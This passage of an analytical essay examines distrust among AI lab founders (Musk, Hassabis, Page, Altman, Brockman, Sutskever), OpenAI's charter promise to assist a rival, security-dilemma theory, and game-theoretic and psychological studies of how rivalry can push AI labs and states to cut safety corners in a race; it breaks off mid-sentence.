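Musk had much less evidence that Hassabis wanted the project in order to rule. Someone who wanted power could have used Hassabis's argument about safety as cover, so it is weak evidence either way. According to the *Book review*, Mallaby also reports that David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, thought Hassabis had a real horror of manipulating people but was so charismatic that he could hardly avoid controlling his colleagues. The reviewer saw no sign of this charisma. If Silver was right, a secluded laboratory full of scientists who admired Hassabis might have given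 him more power than he intended to take.

The single project and Project Mario need to be judged together. A single project that Google owned outright would have answered to Google's shareholders and executives, but with the nine-member board it would have answered partly to outsiders. Musk knew about the single project, which was alarming on its own, but probably not about the board, which might have made it tolerable. His fear could therefore have been quite reasonable given what he knew in 2018, but still too strong.

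Altman was still offering Musk news of Hassabis in March 2019, when he wrote that he had "some mild Demis updates to share", according to a trial exhibit that Digitpatrox describes. Musk agreed to talk by phone, and nothing more of the conversation is public. He was at least still willing to hear more, but this doesn't settle how open he was, because people with closed minds also collect news about their enemies.

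The evidence that Musk held an inherent bad faith model of Hassabis is weak. To establish it, we would need a friendly act by Hassabis that required a sacrifice, and that Musk knew about but explained away. The 2014 safety board comes closest, but Musk was right that it had no power.

### A promise to help a rival

In April 2018, OpenAI's leaders put in writing that they were willing to trust a rival. In its Charter, OpenAI described a danger that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

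This promise was almost the opposite of a bad faith model, because OpenAI accepted that a competitor might deserve its help. It also brought OpenAI surprisingly close to Hassabis's position, since if the leading labs all kept such a promise, a single project would carry out the last stage of development. OpenAI's founders had at first wanted many AI systems to keep one another in check, but they now accepted that at some point competition would do more harm than good.

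Musk saw a draft about a week before publication. Altman asked for his thoughts, and Musk replied within the hour, "Sounds fine." He had already left the board, and so short a reply is weak evidence that he had considered that the promise might mean helping DeepMind. But he did not object to it, though taken literally it might one day have obliged OpenAI to work for Hassabis.

OpenAI didn't define "value-aligned" or say who would decide whether a rival qualified. By default, OpenAI's own leaders would decide, and they would lose their independence and perhaps a great deal of money if they said yes. Suppose they would help a rival only if they thought the chance that it was hostile was 10 percent or less. Starting from 80 percent, a leader with ordinary distrust would reach that threshold after three friendly acts of the kind in the table above, but a leader who gave friendly acts no weight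 would never reach it. He could sincerely intend to keep the promise and still decide every time that the rival didn't qualify.

OpenAI needed some discretion. An unconditional promise to help whoever was ahead would have been reckless, because OpenAI might have had to speed up a careless or malicious project. But it could have limited its discretion by listing in advance what a rival would have to do to qualify, or by letting an outsider judge. With a list, Hassabis would have known what evidence to provide, and OpenAI's leaders would have found it harder to change the standard later.

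One commenter on the email archives doubted that founders like Musk and Altman would ever have accepted another lab as good enough. The commenter argued that people who want to do the most important thing in the world, and believe they can do it better than anyone else, will find something wrong with whoever is already doing it. On this view, the founders would have found another objection even without Page's remarks about digital minds or Hassabis's hope for a single project. This is the motivated bias that Jervis described. If this view is right, such founders will seldom try to join a competitor's project and improve it.

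OpenAI's behaviour only partly fits that prediction. In March 2019 its leaders repeated in a draft announcement that they were willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors". This was an awkward thing to volunteer when they were about to ask investors for billions of dollars. Around the same time, according to four people familiar with the episode, OpenAI offered DeepMind a joint venture on advanced AI, and Hassabis declined. Anonymous sources are weak evidence, and a joint venture between equals is a much smaller concession than stopping work to help a rival. But if the sources are right, OpenAI's leaders still thought cooperation with Hassabis was possible after years of hearing Musk talk about him.

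OpenAI mentioned the promise again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The board came closest to acting on it in November 2023, when it held unsuccessful merger talks with Anthropic in the days after firing Altman. But the directors were trying to save a company in crisis, and nobody had established that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

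By 2026 OpenAI was saying much less about helping rivals. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected periods when OpenAI would have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not mention stopping work to assist a competitor. OpenAI kept that promise in the Charter on its website and did not announce that it had withdrawn it, so Euronews (2026) went a little too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

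The promise had also become harder to apply. OpenAI's founders wrote it when they could imagine one lab pulling clearly ahead. With several labs close together, each can believe that it will build AGI first, and then none will conclude that a rival is ahead and that the promise applies. A lab that did admit to being behind would still have to choose which competitor to help, and so which leaders to trust.

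## How suspicion provokes suspicion

A founder who distrusts a rival usually acts on it, such as by hiring faster or starting his own lab. The rival sees what he did but not why, and may begin to distrust him in return.

Scholars of international relations call this problem the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. A country that fears attack builds up its army. Its neighbours can't be sure the army is only for defence, so they build up their own. The first country may then end up less safe than before, even if nobody wants a war.

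In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress can't move, so it doesn't frighten the neighbours much, but a tank could be for attack or defence. AI labs were more like tanks, because a researcher whom OpenAI hired to make AGI safe would do much the same work as one it hired to build AGI first. Recruiting can also be more threatening than buying tanks, because hiring a rival's scientist directly weakens the rival.

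When the dilemma repeats, it can become a spiral, in which each side's defensive steps look aggressive to the other and provoke further steps. Jervis traced spirals to people's mistaken assumption that a rival knows their intentions are peaceful. If the rival arms anyway, they conclude that he can't be doing it out of fear and must be planning to attack.

When two sides both make this mistake, each may form the same hostile picture of the other, called a mirror image. Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Moscow-born American psychologist, described one in *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961). On a visit to the Soviet Union in 1960, he talked in Russian with people he met, who told him that the American government exploited and deceived its people, lacked their real support, was aggressive, couldn't be trusted, and was following a policy close to madness. Americans believed the same five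 things about the Soviet government.

Bronfenbrenner also described American schoolchildren looking at photographs of Russian roads lined with young trees. One child guessed that the trees were there to stop people from seeing what lay beyond the road, and another guessed that planting them made work for prisoners. When their teacher asked why American roads had trees, the children suggested they were for shade.

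His evidence was informal, and he didn't show that the two pictures were equally false. Two people who call each other liars hold mirror-image views, but one of them may be right.

### Reassurance or firmness

Jervis contrasted the spiral model with the deterrence model, which gives almost the opposite advice. In the spiral model, a frightened rival calms down when reassured and becomes more dangerous when threatened. In the deterrence model, wars start because an aggressor thinks its opponents are weak, and reassuring it invites more demands. The standard example is the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He occupied most of the rest less than six months later.

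Each model fits some conflicts. A founder can't choose between them without knowing what his rival wants, and he is usually unsure of that.

Musk was closer to the deterrence model when he described OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. But a deterrent threat has to be conditional, so that the rival can avoid the penalty by behaving well. At least until OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, there was nothing Hassabis could have done to make it stop competing with him. OpenAI was an attempt to balance DeepMind's power, and it gave Hassabis no particular reason to use that power better.

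The political scientist Andrew Kydd objected to the spiral model in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997). If two countries only want to be safe, both gain from proving it, and they can often do so with a costly signal, an act that an aggressor would lose too much by taking. In December 1988, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw several tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. This was a costly signal because a government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks.

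Suppose that being trusted is worth 5 to a lab, whatever its intentions, and that a certain gesture would cost a benign lab 2 and a hostile lab 10. Only the benign lab will make the gesture, so anyone who sees it can relax. If the gesture costs both labs 1, both will make it and nobody learns anything. In general, a signal separates the two when

cost to a benign lab < value of being trusted < cost to a hostile lab.

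If Kydd is right, mutual fear alone doesn't explain why two well-meaning and rational parties become enemies. Something must also have kept them from reassuring each other. Any convincing signal may have required too great a sacrifice, or the other side may have missed or misread it. It's also possible that they understood each other correctly, and one of them really did want something that would harm the other.

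OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit and promised to share their research. This could have been a credible signal of their motives, because a lab that secretly wanted a monopoly would lose a lot by giving its discoveries away. But three weeks after the launch, Hassabis told Musk that this openness was dangerous. He had also hoped that one project would build AGI, so even a sincere second lab was bad news for him. Better signals could have reduced his suspicion of the founders' motives, but not this conflict of aims.

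### The meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind's safety board was an attempt at reassurance, since Hassabis and his co-founders had insisted on it when they sold the company. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) dates the board's only meeting to 14 August 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. The longer version of the article, ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), describes the meeting based on accounts from people familiar with it.

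Google sent Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. Hoffman also attended, as did Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. Suleyman gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI could spread disinformation and destroy countless jobs, that the public would blame Google, and that Google would need to share its wealth. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it took away.

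Musk dismissed the board as "basically bullshit", according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). But the main disagreement was between DeepMind and Google, so he could have concluded that DeepMind's founders were useful allies.

Instead, Hassabis came to think that Musk had betrayed him. OpenAI launched four months later with money from Musk and Hoffman. According to Mallaby, Hassabis was angry because he had invited both men in good faith, and they had used what they heard of DeepMind's plans to "double-cross him". Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at DeepMind, made a similar complaint after the founders' emails became public. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* quotes him as saying that DeepMind had opened its labs to Musk and others and "they abused our openness". He also called most of the emails' claims about DeepMind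 "absolute rubbish". Hassabis and de Freitas both had reason to take DeepMind's side.

The dates don't quite fit the accusation. On 24 June 2015, seven weeks before the meeting at SpaceX, Altman sent Musk a plan for a lab that would create "the first general AI", and Musk answered, "Agree on all". So Musk can't have got the idea of a rival lab at the meeting. The Verge lists the exchange with Altman among the trial exhibits.

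Although this clears Musk of one charge, he was hosting DeepMind's safety board while planning to help start a competitor, and there is no sign that he told Hassabis. No public evidence shows that he or Hoffman used a particular piece of DeepMind's plans, or that Hoffman knew about Altman's proposal in August. But people who share their plans with an outside adviser usually expect him to tell them if he is about to compete with them.

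Hassabis knew that Musk distrusted Google. R&D World reports that when Musk was trying to stop the sale of DeepMind, he told Hassabis on a Skype call that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry". But that was a warning about Larry Page, and Hassabis could have shared the concern without expecting Musk to found another lab.

Musk saw founding OpenAI as a defensive step, because he thought the safety board was powerless and saw no other way to restrain Google. He was less neutral in private than OpenAI's announcement suggested. In a November 2015 email, he proposed calling the lab "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Hassabis saw that two of the people he had trusted with his plans were funding a competitor, but he couldn't see that email or the fear behind it.

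The safety board never met again. Musk's new lab gave Google a good excuse to stop the meetings, since few companies would keep showing their plans to a competitor, though Google may have had other reasons. If the lab did contribute, Musk slightly reduced Google's accountability by trying to protect himself from its lack of it.

### The contest for Sutskever

OpenAI's most important recruit was Sutskever, who worked at Google. He had studied under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and in 2012 Hinton, Sutskever and another student auctioned themselves. Google won with a bid of $44 million, after DeepMind, then independent, had dropped out early. AI News' *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2026) reports that Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI.

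Musk said in pretrial testimony that Page, Brin and Hassabis "did everything they could to keep Ilya". They probably did, but any company that had spent so much to hire a scientist would fight to keep him, so their effort doesn't show that they wanted to harm OpenAI.

Sutskever took a long time to decide. In a 20 November email that OpenAI published, Altman was already planning to put him on the board of directors, but on the morning of the launch Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Altman replied at 12:15 that Sutskever had just given his word. At the trial, Musk and Brockman both claimed credit for recruiting him. Brockman testified that Sutskever kept committing and then wavering, until Brockman got a yes by text message shortly before the announcement, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. Musk's question suggests that he didn't get the final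 yes himself, though he may have done much of the earlier persuading.

Musk has said that recruiting Sutskever ended his friendship with Page. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as saying that afterwards "Larry Page refused to speak to me ever again", and he had said much the same in his pretrial testimony. But Metz and colleagues wrote that the two men stopped speaking soon after they argued at Musk's birthday party in July, and that Musk had called Page's "specieist" insult "the last straw".

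The two stories differ over who ended the friendship and when. Musk ended it if the reason was the insult, and Page did if the reason was Sutskever. Both stories may be partly true, since Musk could have cooled towards Page in July and Page could have cut him off in December. It is hard to say more without Page's own account.

If Page did break with Musk over Sutskever, their split is the clearest case of suspicion provoking suspicion in the founders' early history. Musk thought he was building a defence against Google, and Page thought a friend had taken one of his best scientists. The split also deprived Musk of his easiest way to find out what Page intended.

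### Counteroffers and pay rises

On launch day, Altman passed on the rumour of DeepMind's counteroffers and added that DeepMind had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the main machine learning conference, where labs routinely recruited.

The offers that Brockman listed for Musk in February 2016 make the rumour look doubtful:

| Company | Researcher | Offer or pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | "John", presumably John Schulman | $250,000 in total |
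| Google | Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
| Facebook | Andrew Tulloch | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Facebook | Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million, offered verbally |

DeepMind's offer was the lowest. OpenAI had originally offered its founding researchers $175,000 each. The day after the launch, it raised that to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. The new figure was more than DeepMind had offered Schulman, though he thought he could have negotiated up to $300,000. DeepMind may have made him that offer before OpenAI existed, and may have made bigger offers that Brockman didn't know about. But nothing on Brockman's list indicates that DeepMind was paying extraordinary sums to ruin a competitor.

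OpenAI's leaders raised pay because they believed they were about to lose their team. But they were also paying less than Google or Facebook and would soon have had to raise salaries anyway to compete. By February they were recruiting Goodfellow from Google Brain, and Brockman expected Google to fight to keep him. Each company could describe its own offers as protecting its staff and the other's as poaching.

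OpenAI also made itself look stronger than it was. In November, Musk had told Brockman and Altman to announce $1 billion in funding rather than $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever others didn't provide, so he may not have thought of it as a bluff, but he eventually gave $38 million. The large figure helped recruit scientists, who needed to believe the lab would survive. Google and DeepMind saw the same figure, and could reasonably have prepared for a much richer competitor than they faced.

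In May 2016, Google's policy staff worried that OpenAI would turn the public against closed-source AI. According to The Verge, Brockman planned to reassure them by saying that OpenAI had no problem with companies keeping things proprietary and might earn revenue itself one day. Under the spiral model, this kind of reassurance is the right step, but it was too easy to give to prove much.

A spiral also needs the rival to keep responding, and there is little sign that DeepMind kept responding after the first few months. AlphaGo frightened Musk in early 2016, but it had beaten its first professional player in October 2015, before OpenAI existed. DeepMind's leaders then looked down on OpenAI's research for years. Musk's alarm kept growing because DeepMind kept succeeding, and DeepMind would probably have pursued most of the same work if OpenAI had never existed. DeepMind's internal emails might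 show a stronger reaction, but judging by the public evidence, there was a short spiral in late 2015, and then one side was much more worried than the other for a long time.

The mirror image was also incomplete. Each side thought the other untrustworthy, and the rumours Zilis passed on in 2018, that Hassabis's own staff were hiding from him, resemble the Cold War belief that the enemy's people secretly dislike their government. But Hassabis accused Musk of a betrayal that had already happened, which is much easier to check than Musk's fear that Hassabis might one day create a dictatorship.

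### The email of 20 September 2017

Two years later, OpenAI's founders turned the same suspicion on one another. During negotiations over a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever proposed that Musk own 51.2 percent of it and that they and Altman own about 11 percent each. The two then changed their minds and explained why in an email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints. They admitted that they had kept quiet about several concerns for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

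Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while saying that he hated being a chief executive. They expected him to eventually choose to keep control, whatever he intended at the time. Musk had argued that their ability to leave would protect them. They replied that once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. They then compared him with Hassabis, who they and Musk all feared could become a dictator.

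Their complaint about Altman was instead that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, because they didn't understand what he wanted and his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. They asked him whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals.

Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, or else he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Zilis then told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, and that he wanted ten days away to work out how much he could trust them. Two days after the email, each of the four founders distrusted at least one of the others. At the trial, Musk still said that his co-founders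 "were frankly not being entirely honest with me", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*.

Brockman and Sutskever may have learned to be suspicious from years of talk about Hassabis, or they may have been applying a principle against one-person control. If they were acting on principle, they should have held that principle before the quarrel and applied it to friends as well as rivals, and a different structure should have satisfied them. If they had picked up distrust from others, they would mainly have doubted people's motives, and new voting rules wouldn't have helped much.

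The part of the email about Musk seems to rest on a principle. Musk had stated it himself in April 2016, when he told his chief of staff that nobody should let AI's power be "controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI. Zilis's notes from 28 August 2017, three weeks before the email, record that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They were willing to let Musk have nearly full control for the first two or three years. In September they objected to a structure in which he could become a dictator "if [he] chose to", which would be a problem even if he never did.

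But they had nearly given up this principle. In the email, they admitted that thinking about their financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing the point. Brockman had written in his journal that August, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" When Altman cited the same principle at the trial, he also said that Musk was not a good fit for the company, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Someone can sincerely hold a principle and still find it more persuasive when it rules out a person he doesn't want to work for.

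The principle doesn't explain the questions about Altman, who would have owned about 11 percent. In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever praised him as a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk who had held firm on control when they were ready to ignore the issue. They relied on Altman to restrain Musk but didn't understand Altman's motives. They distrusted him personally, but that distrust seems to have come from what he told them during the negotiation rather than from their fear of Hassabis.

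Sutskever's distrust of Altman either lasted or returned. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony that he spent about a year gathering evidence to show the board what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", before voting to remove him in November 2023. That doesn't prove he was right in 2017, and he worked with Altman for six years after that. But it makes it less likely that the questions in the email came only from a passing mood at the end of a tense negotiation.

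Fear of Hassabis probably influenced the email by giving Brockman and Sutskever an argument against Musk's request for control. They had heard Musk describe the danger of an AGI dictator for two years, and he could hardly reject that argument without giving up his own case against DeepMind.

They also tried to reassure Musk by writing that they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up their equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable". Doing so would have been strong evidence that they were sincere, because two people who planned to use Musk's money for their own start-up would need equity and control. But they gave up nothing until somebody accepted the offer, and Musk ended the discussions without testing whether they meant it.

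## How hostility between rivals can speed up a race

Suspicion between founders can speed up a race only if they act on it. A founder who fears a rival might start a lab that would not otherwise exist, put more money and work into an existing one, or release systems after less testing.

More entrants can bring AGI forward even if nobody works any harder. Suppose each lab has a 10 percent chance per year of finding a missing idea, so a lone lab would need ten years on average. If two labs search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 19 percent, and the average wait falls to a little over five years. In practice the gain would be smaller, because labs that try the same approaches tend to succeed or fail together, and a new lab that hires its researchers from the old one slows the old one down. A new lab speeds up the race most when it attracts people and money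 that would have gone elsewhere.

More effort would raise a lab's own 10 percent. Less caution can also make AGI arrive sooner, but it makes the result more dangerous. A founder can cause one of these effects without the others. For example, someone who starts a lab because he thinks his rival is reckless may test his systems more thoroughly than the rival does.

### A model of cutting corners

Two years before OpenAI was launched, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how hostility could lead competing teams to neglect safety. Their model has four quantities:

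- *n* is the number of teams.
- *μ* is the range of capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, meaning how bad it is for a team if another team succeeds.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins safely, and if *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

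Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose that all teams choose the same *s*, and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has added a risk of disaster that costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

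*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If *e* falls to 0.5, each team chooses *s* = 1, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

| Number of teams (*μ* = 1) | Risk at *e* = 0.25 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 | Risk at *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
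| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 80% |

The formula applies only to two or more teams. A lone team wins whatever its score, so it has no reason to cut safety, however much it would hate to lose. Because the formula multiplies the number of teams, *n*, by their enmity, *e*, doubling either does the same damage. A hostile founder who starts a new lab may increase both.

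The outcome also depends on the technology. If *μ* is 2 instead of 1, even two teams with *e* = 1 choose complete safety, because skimping on safety would seldom change who wins.

### How much of the enmity is personal

In this model, even a founder who likes all his competitors has some enmity toward them, because he would rather have the profits himself. His enmity, *e*, is higher if he thinks a rival would become a dictator, and higher still if he can't stand that rival.

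The effect of a personal grudge depends on how much enmity there would be without it. With two teams and *μ* = 1, raising *e* from 0.2 to 0.3 does not change the risk of disaster. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the risk from 0 to 17 percent, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 increases the risk from 44 to 50 percent. So a grudge that might be harmless between labs with little else dividing them can do a lot of damage when money has already made them almost willing to cut corners.

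Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, which fits the founders poorly, since Musk seems to have worried about DeepMind for years while its leaders looked down on OpenAI. If we solve the same equations with *e* = 1 for one team and *e* = 0.5 for the other, the more hostile team chooses a safety level of about 0.68. The milder team chooses about 0.78, though it would have chosen 1 against a rival like itself. One hostile team is therefore enough to make both less careful, and the risk of disaster is about 28 percent.

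The milder team would also choose a safety level of 0.78 if it merely believed that its rival had an enmity of 1. Suppose the rival's enmity is really 0.5 as well. When the rival sees the first team choose 0.78, its best response is to lower its own safety from 1 to about 0.86. If the first team then responds to the rival's actual behaviour, it will choose a level slightly above 0.86, the rival will go slightly higher still, and both will gradually return to complete safety. Safety stays low only if the first team goes on believing that the rival is hostile, whatever the rival does.

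### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result was that information makes the race more dangerous. They repeated the calculation for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams and *μ* = 1, their formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Risk at *e* close to 0 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 | Risk at *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
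| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | About 33% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | About 0% | 42% | 67% |

If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, because they are unlikely to win otherwise. Ending the hostility between founders would then remove only about half of the risk, because the rest comes from the structure of the race. Even teams that hardly mind who wins have a reason to cut corners, since a team that took more care would lose some of its chance of winning, mostly to weaker teams that took less.

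If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, capped at 1. With *e* = 0.5, a team that is ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it wrongly thinks it is ahead by only 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 80 percent. Musk's advice to always overestimate competitors would be very dangerous for a leader in this position.

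Armstrong and colleagues thought that the real state of AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance. Organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Labs now know more because they can test their rivals' products, though not unreleased models.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a paper about the United States and China, treats uncertainty as a danger instead. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead, and both may go into a conflict expecting to win. The paper reaches a different conclusion from the 2013 model partly because it considers war as well as safety. The 2013 model also assumes that uncertain teams know the range of possible capabilities and treat every value as equally likely, whereas a frightened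 founder may assume the worst about his rival.

The model leaves out two of the three ways in which hostility could speed up a race. The number of teams is fixed, so nobody can start a lab out of fear, and capability is set by luck, so no team can raise it by working harder. The model also has only one prize, and the race ends when a team wins it. Real AI companies sell a series of products, and a company that releases an unsafe one may lose customers before it releases the next. The model shows how hostility could make labs less careful, but its percentages depend on invented inputs and are not forecasts for any real lab.

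### Runners, footballers and students

Psychologists have tested whether people behave differently towards a rival. In *Whatever it takes*, Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) define rivalry as a relationship that makes competing against a particular opponent matter more than the tangible stakes would explain. It tends to develop between similar people who compete often and have close results, and it can be one-sided.

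The best evidence about effort comes from Gavin Kilduff's study of an amateur running club. He scored pairs of runners to identify likely rivals, then compared each runner's times with and without a rival in the race. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Upside of Rivalry*, the study covered 82 runners and 112 races, and people ran about 4.92 seconds per kilometre faster against a rival. Someone who normally runs five kilometres in 25 minutes would finish about 25 seconds sooner, or less than 2 percent faster.

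Runner's World reports that the rivals finished an average of 9 seconds per kilometre apart, so they were probably not just friends running side by side. But Kilduff did not decide who entered which race. Thomas Britt, another psychologist, praised the design in Science News' *To do your best, find a rival*, but said the link was not quite proof that rivals made people run faster.

To study misconduct, Kilduff and colleagues then counted the yellow and red cards in 2,788 matches in Serie A, Italy's top football league, treating teams from the same city as rivals. Referees gave an average of 6.03 yellow cards in matches between rivals and 4.25 in other matches. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for attendance, how close the teams were in the league and how strict the referee usually was. Referees may still have been quicker to punish players in matches where they expected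 trouble.

Experiments avoid that problem. In one, students at Ohio State University could earn 80 cents instead of 40 by lying to a student from another university, which the researchers chose at random. Twelve of 24 students lied when it was the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great sporting rival, compared with 5 of 41 when it was Berkeley or Virginia. The groups were small, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The students' dislike of the other university didn't explain the result.

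In two further experiments, people played car dealers who were selling a piece of equipment and could mislead the buyer about another offer. In the first, 56 percent of those facing a rival misled him, compared with 33 percent of those facing an ordinary competitor. But the two groups were about equally likely to lie about the actual figure. Rivalry mainly increased vaguer deceptions, such as calling a poor offer "very good". In the second experiment, participants imagined negotiating with somebody they knew:

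| Imagined buyer | Share who used deception |
|---|---|
| A personal rival | 47% |
| A competitor who was not a rival | 25% |
| An acquaintance | 19% |

The difference between the last two groups was small enough to be due to chance, so most of the effect came from rivalry rather than competition itself.

The last experiment also suggests why. People felt that their self-worth and status depended more on beating a rival than on beating an ordinary competitor, so they cared more about winning than about how they won. They did not feel more threatened by a rival. The research is therefore a better guide to founders who wanted to beat one another than to founders who feared one another. Musk's worry that Hassabis might become a dictator was a fear, although Musk may also have wanted to beat him.

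Rivalry can also make people take more risks. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) found that people took more risks against rivals in both an archival study and a laboratory experiment. The opposite result was also plausible, because people under threat often fall back on cautious, familiar strategies.

These studies are only indirect evidence about AI companies. Kilduff and colleagues had not tested firms, though they expected similar results because a few powerful people often decide what a company does. Some differences between AI labs and the people studied make a large effect on labs less likely. A runner can go faster by trying harder, but a lab also needs chips, data and thousands of employees, most of whom have never met the rival founder. If a lab did speed up by the same proportion as the runners, a five-year project would finish about one month early. Lawyers, boards and customers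 can also stop a founder from doing something that a student in these studies might do for 40 cents.

On the other hand, a founder, unlike a runner, can spend other people's money on winning. Rivalry might lead him to double his budget, which could matter far more than working longer hours himself. Rivalry could also slow him down. Kilduff and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that people preoccupied with a rival may overlook other competitors, keep funding failing projects, or turn down a joint venture that would benefit both sides.

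### Races without a grudge

Strategy games show what happens when the players have no long history as heads of rival labs. In Intelligence Rising, small teams play the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, as they develop increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

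In the game, the companies nearly always raced when all research was public. They hired one another's researchers and told governments how important safety was, but often put off safety work until the end. When a team was about to deploy the game's most advanced AI, the facilitator almost always offered it the chance to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players worked on AI risk or were training to.

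The players raced even though they had no history like Musk's years of worry about Hassabis or his quarrel with Page, and those at conferences had usually never met. This is some evidence for a structural explanation, in which roles and incentives are enough to start a race. The facilitators did not compare friendly teams with hostile ones, so hostility may still speed a race up.

The game is also built to explore a race. Its designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and the game is implicitly zero-sum, so one team's gain tends to be another's loss. The three facilitators helped design it and then wrote the paper. They had filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence is their memory of games played up to four years earlier. Players also have much less reason to be careful than the head of a real company, because a disaster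 in the game means only an unhappy ending for them.

Some games went well, usually because the players cooperated or paused development before they reached AGI. But teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together in only a few games, and in many of those, somebody secretly broke the agreement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the best results came from trust built over years, followed by treaties that each side could verify.

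### When holding back pays

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with the highest enmity thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. But some disasters would be much worse than losing, even to a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues allow for this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that are each deciding whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

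A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does. *W*, the winner's advantage, works much like enmity, and Roussel and colleagues say hostility is one of the things that raise it. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, and that a state that pauses has no chance of it.

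Suppose that the two states are equally capable and fairly certain what it would take to build superintelligence (an uncertainty of 0.1 in the model). The formulas then give two thresholds for *C*:

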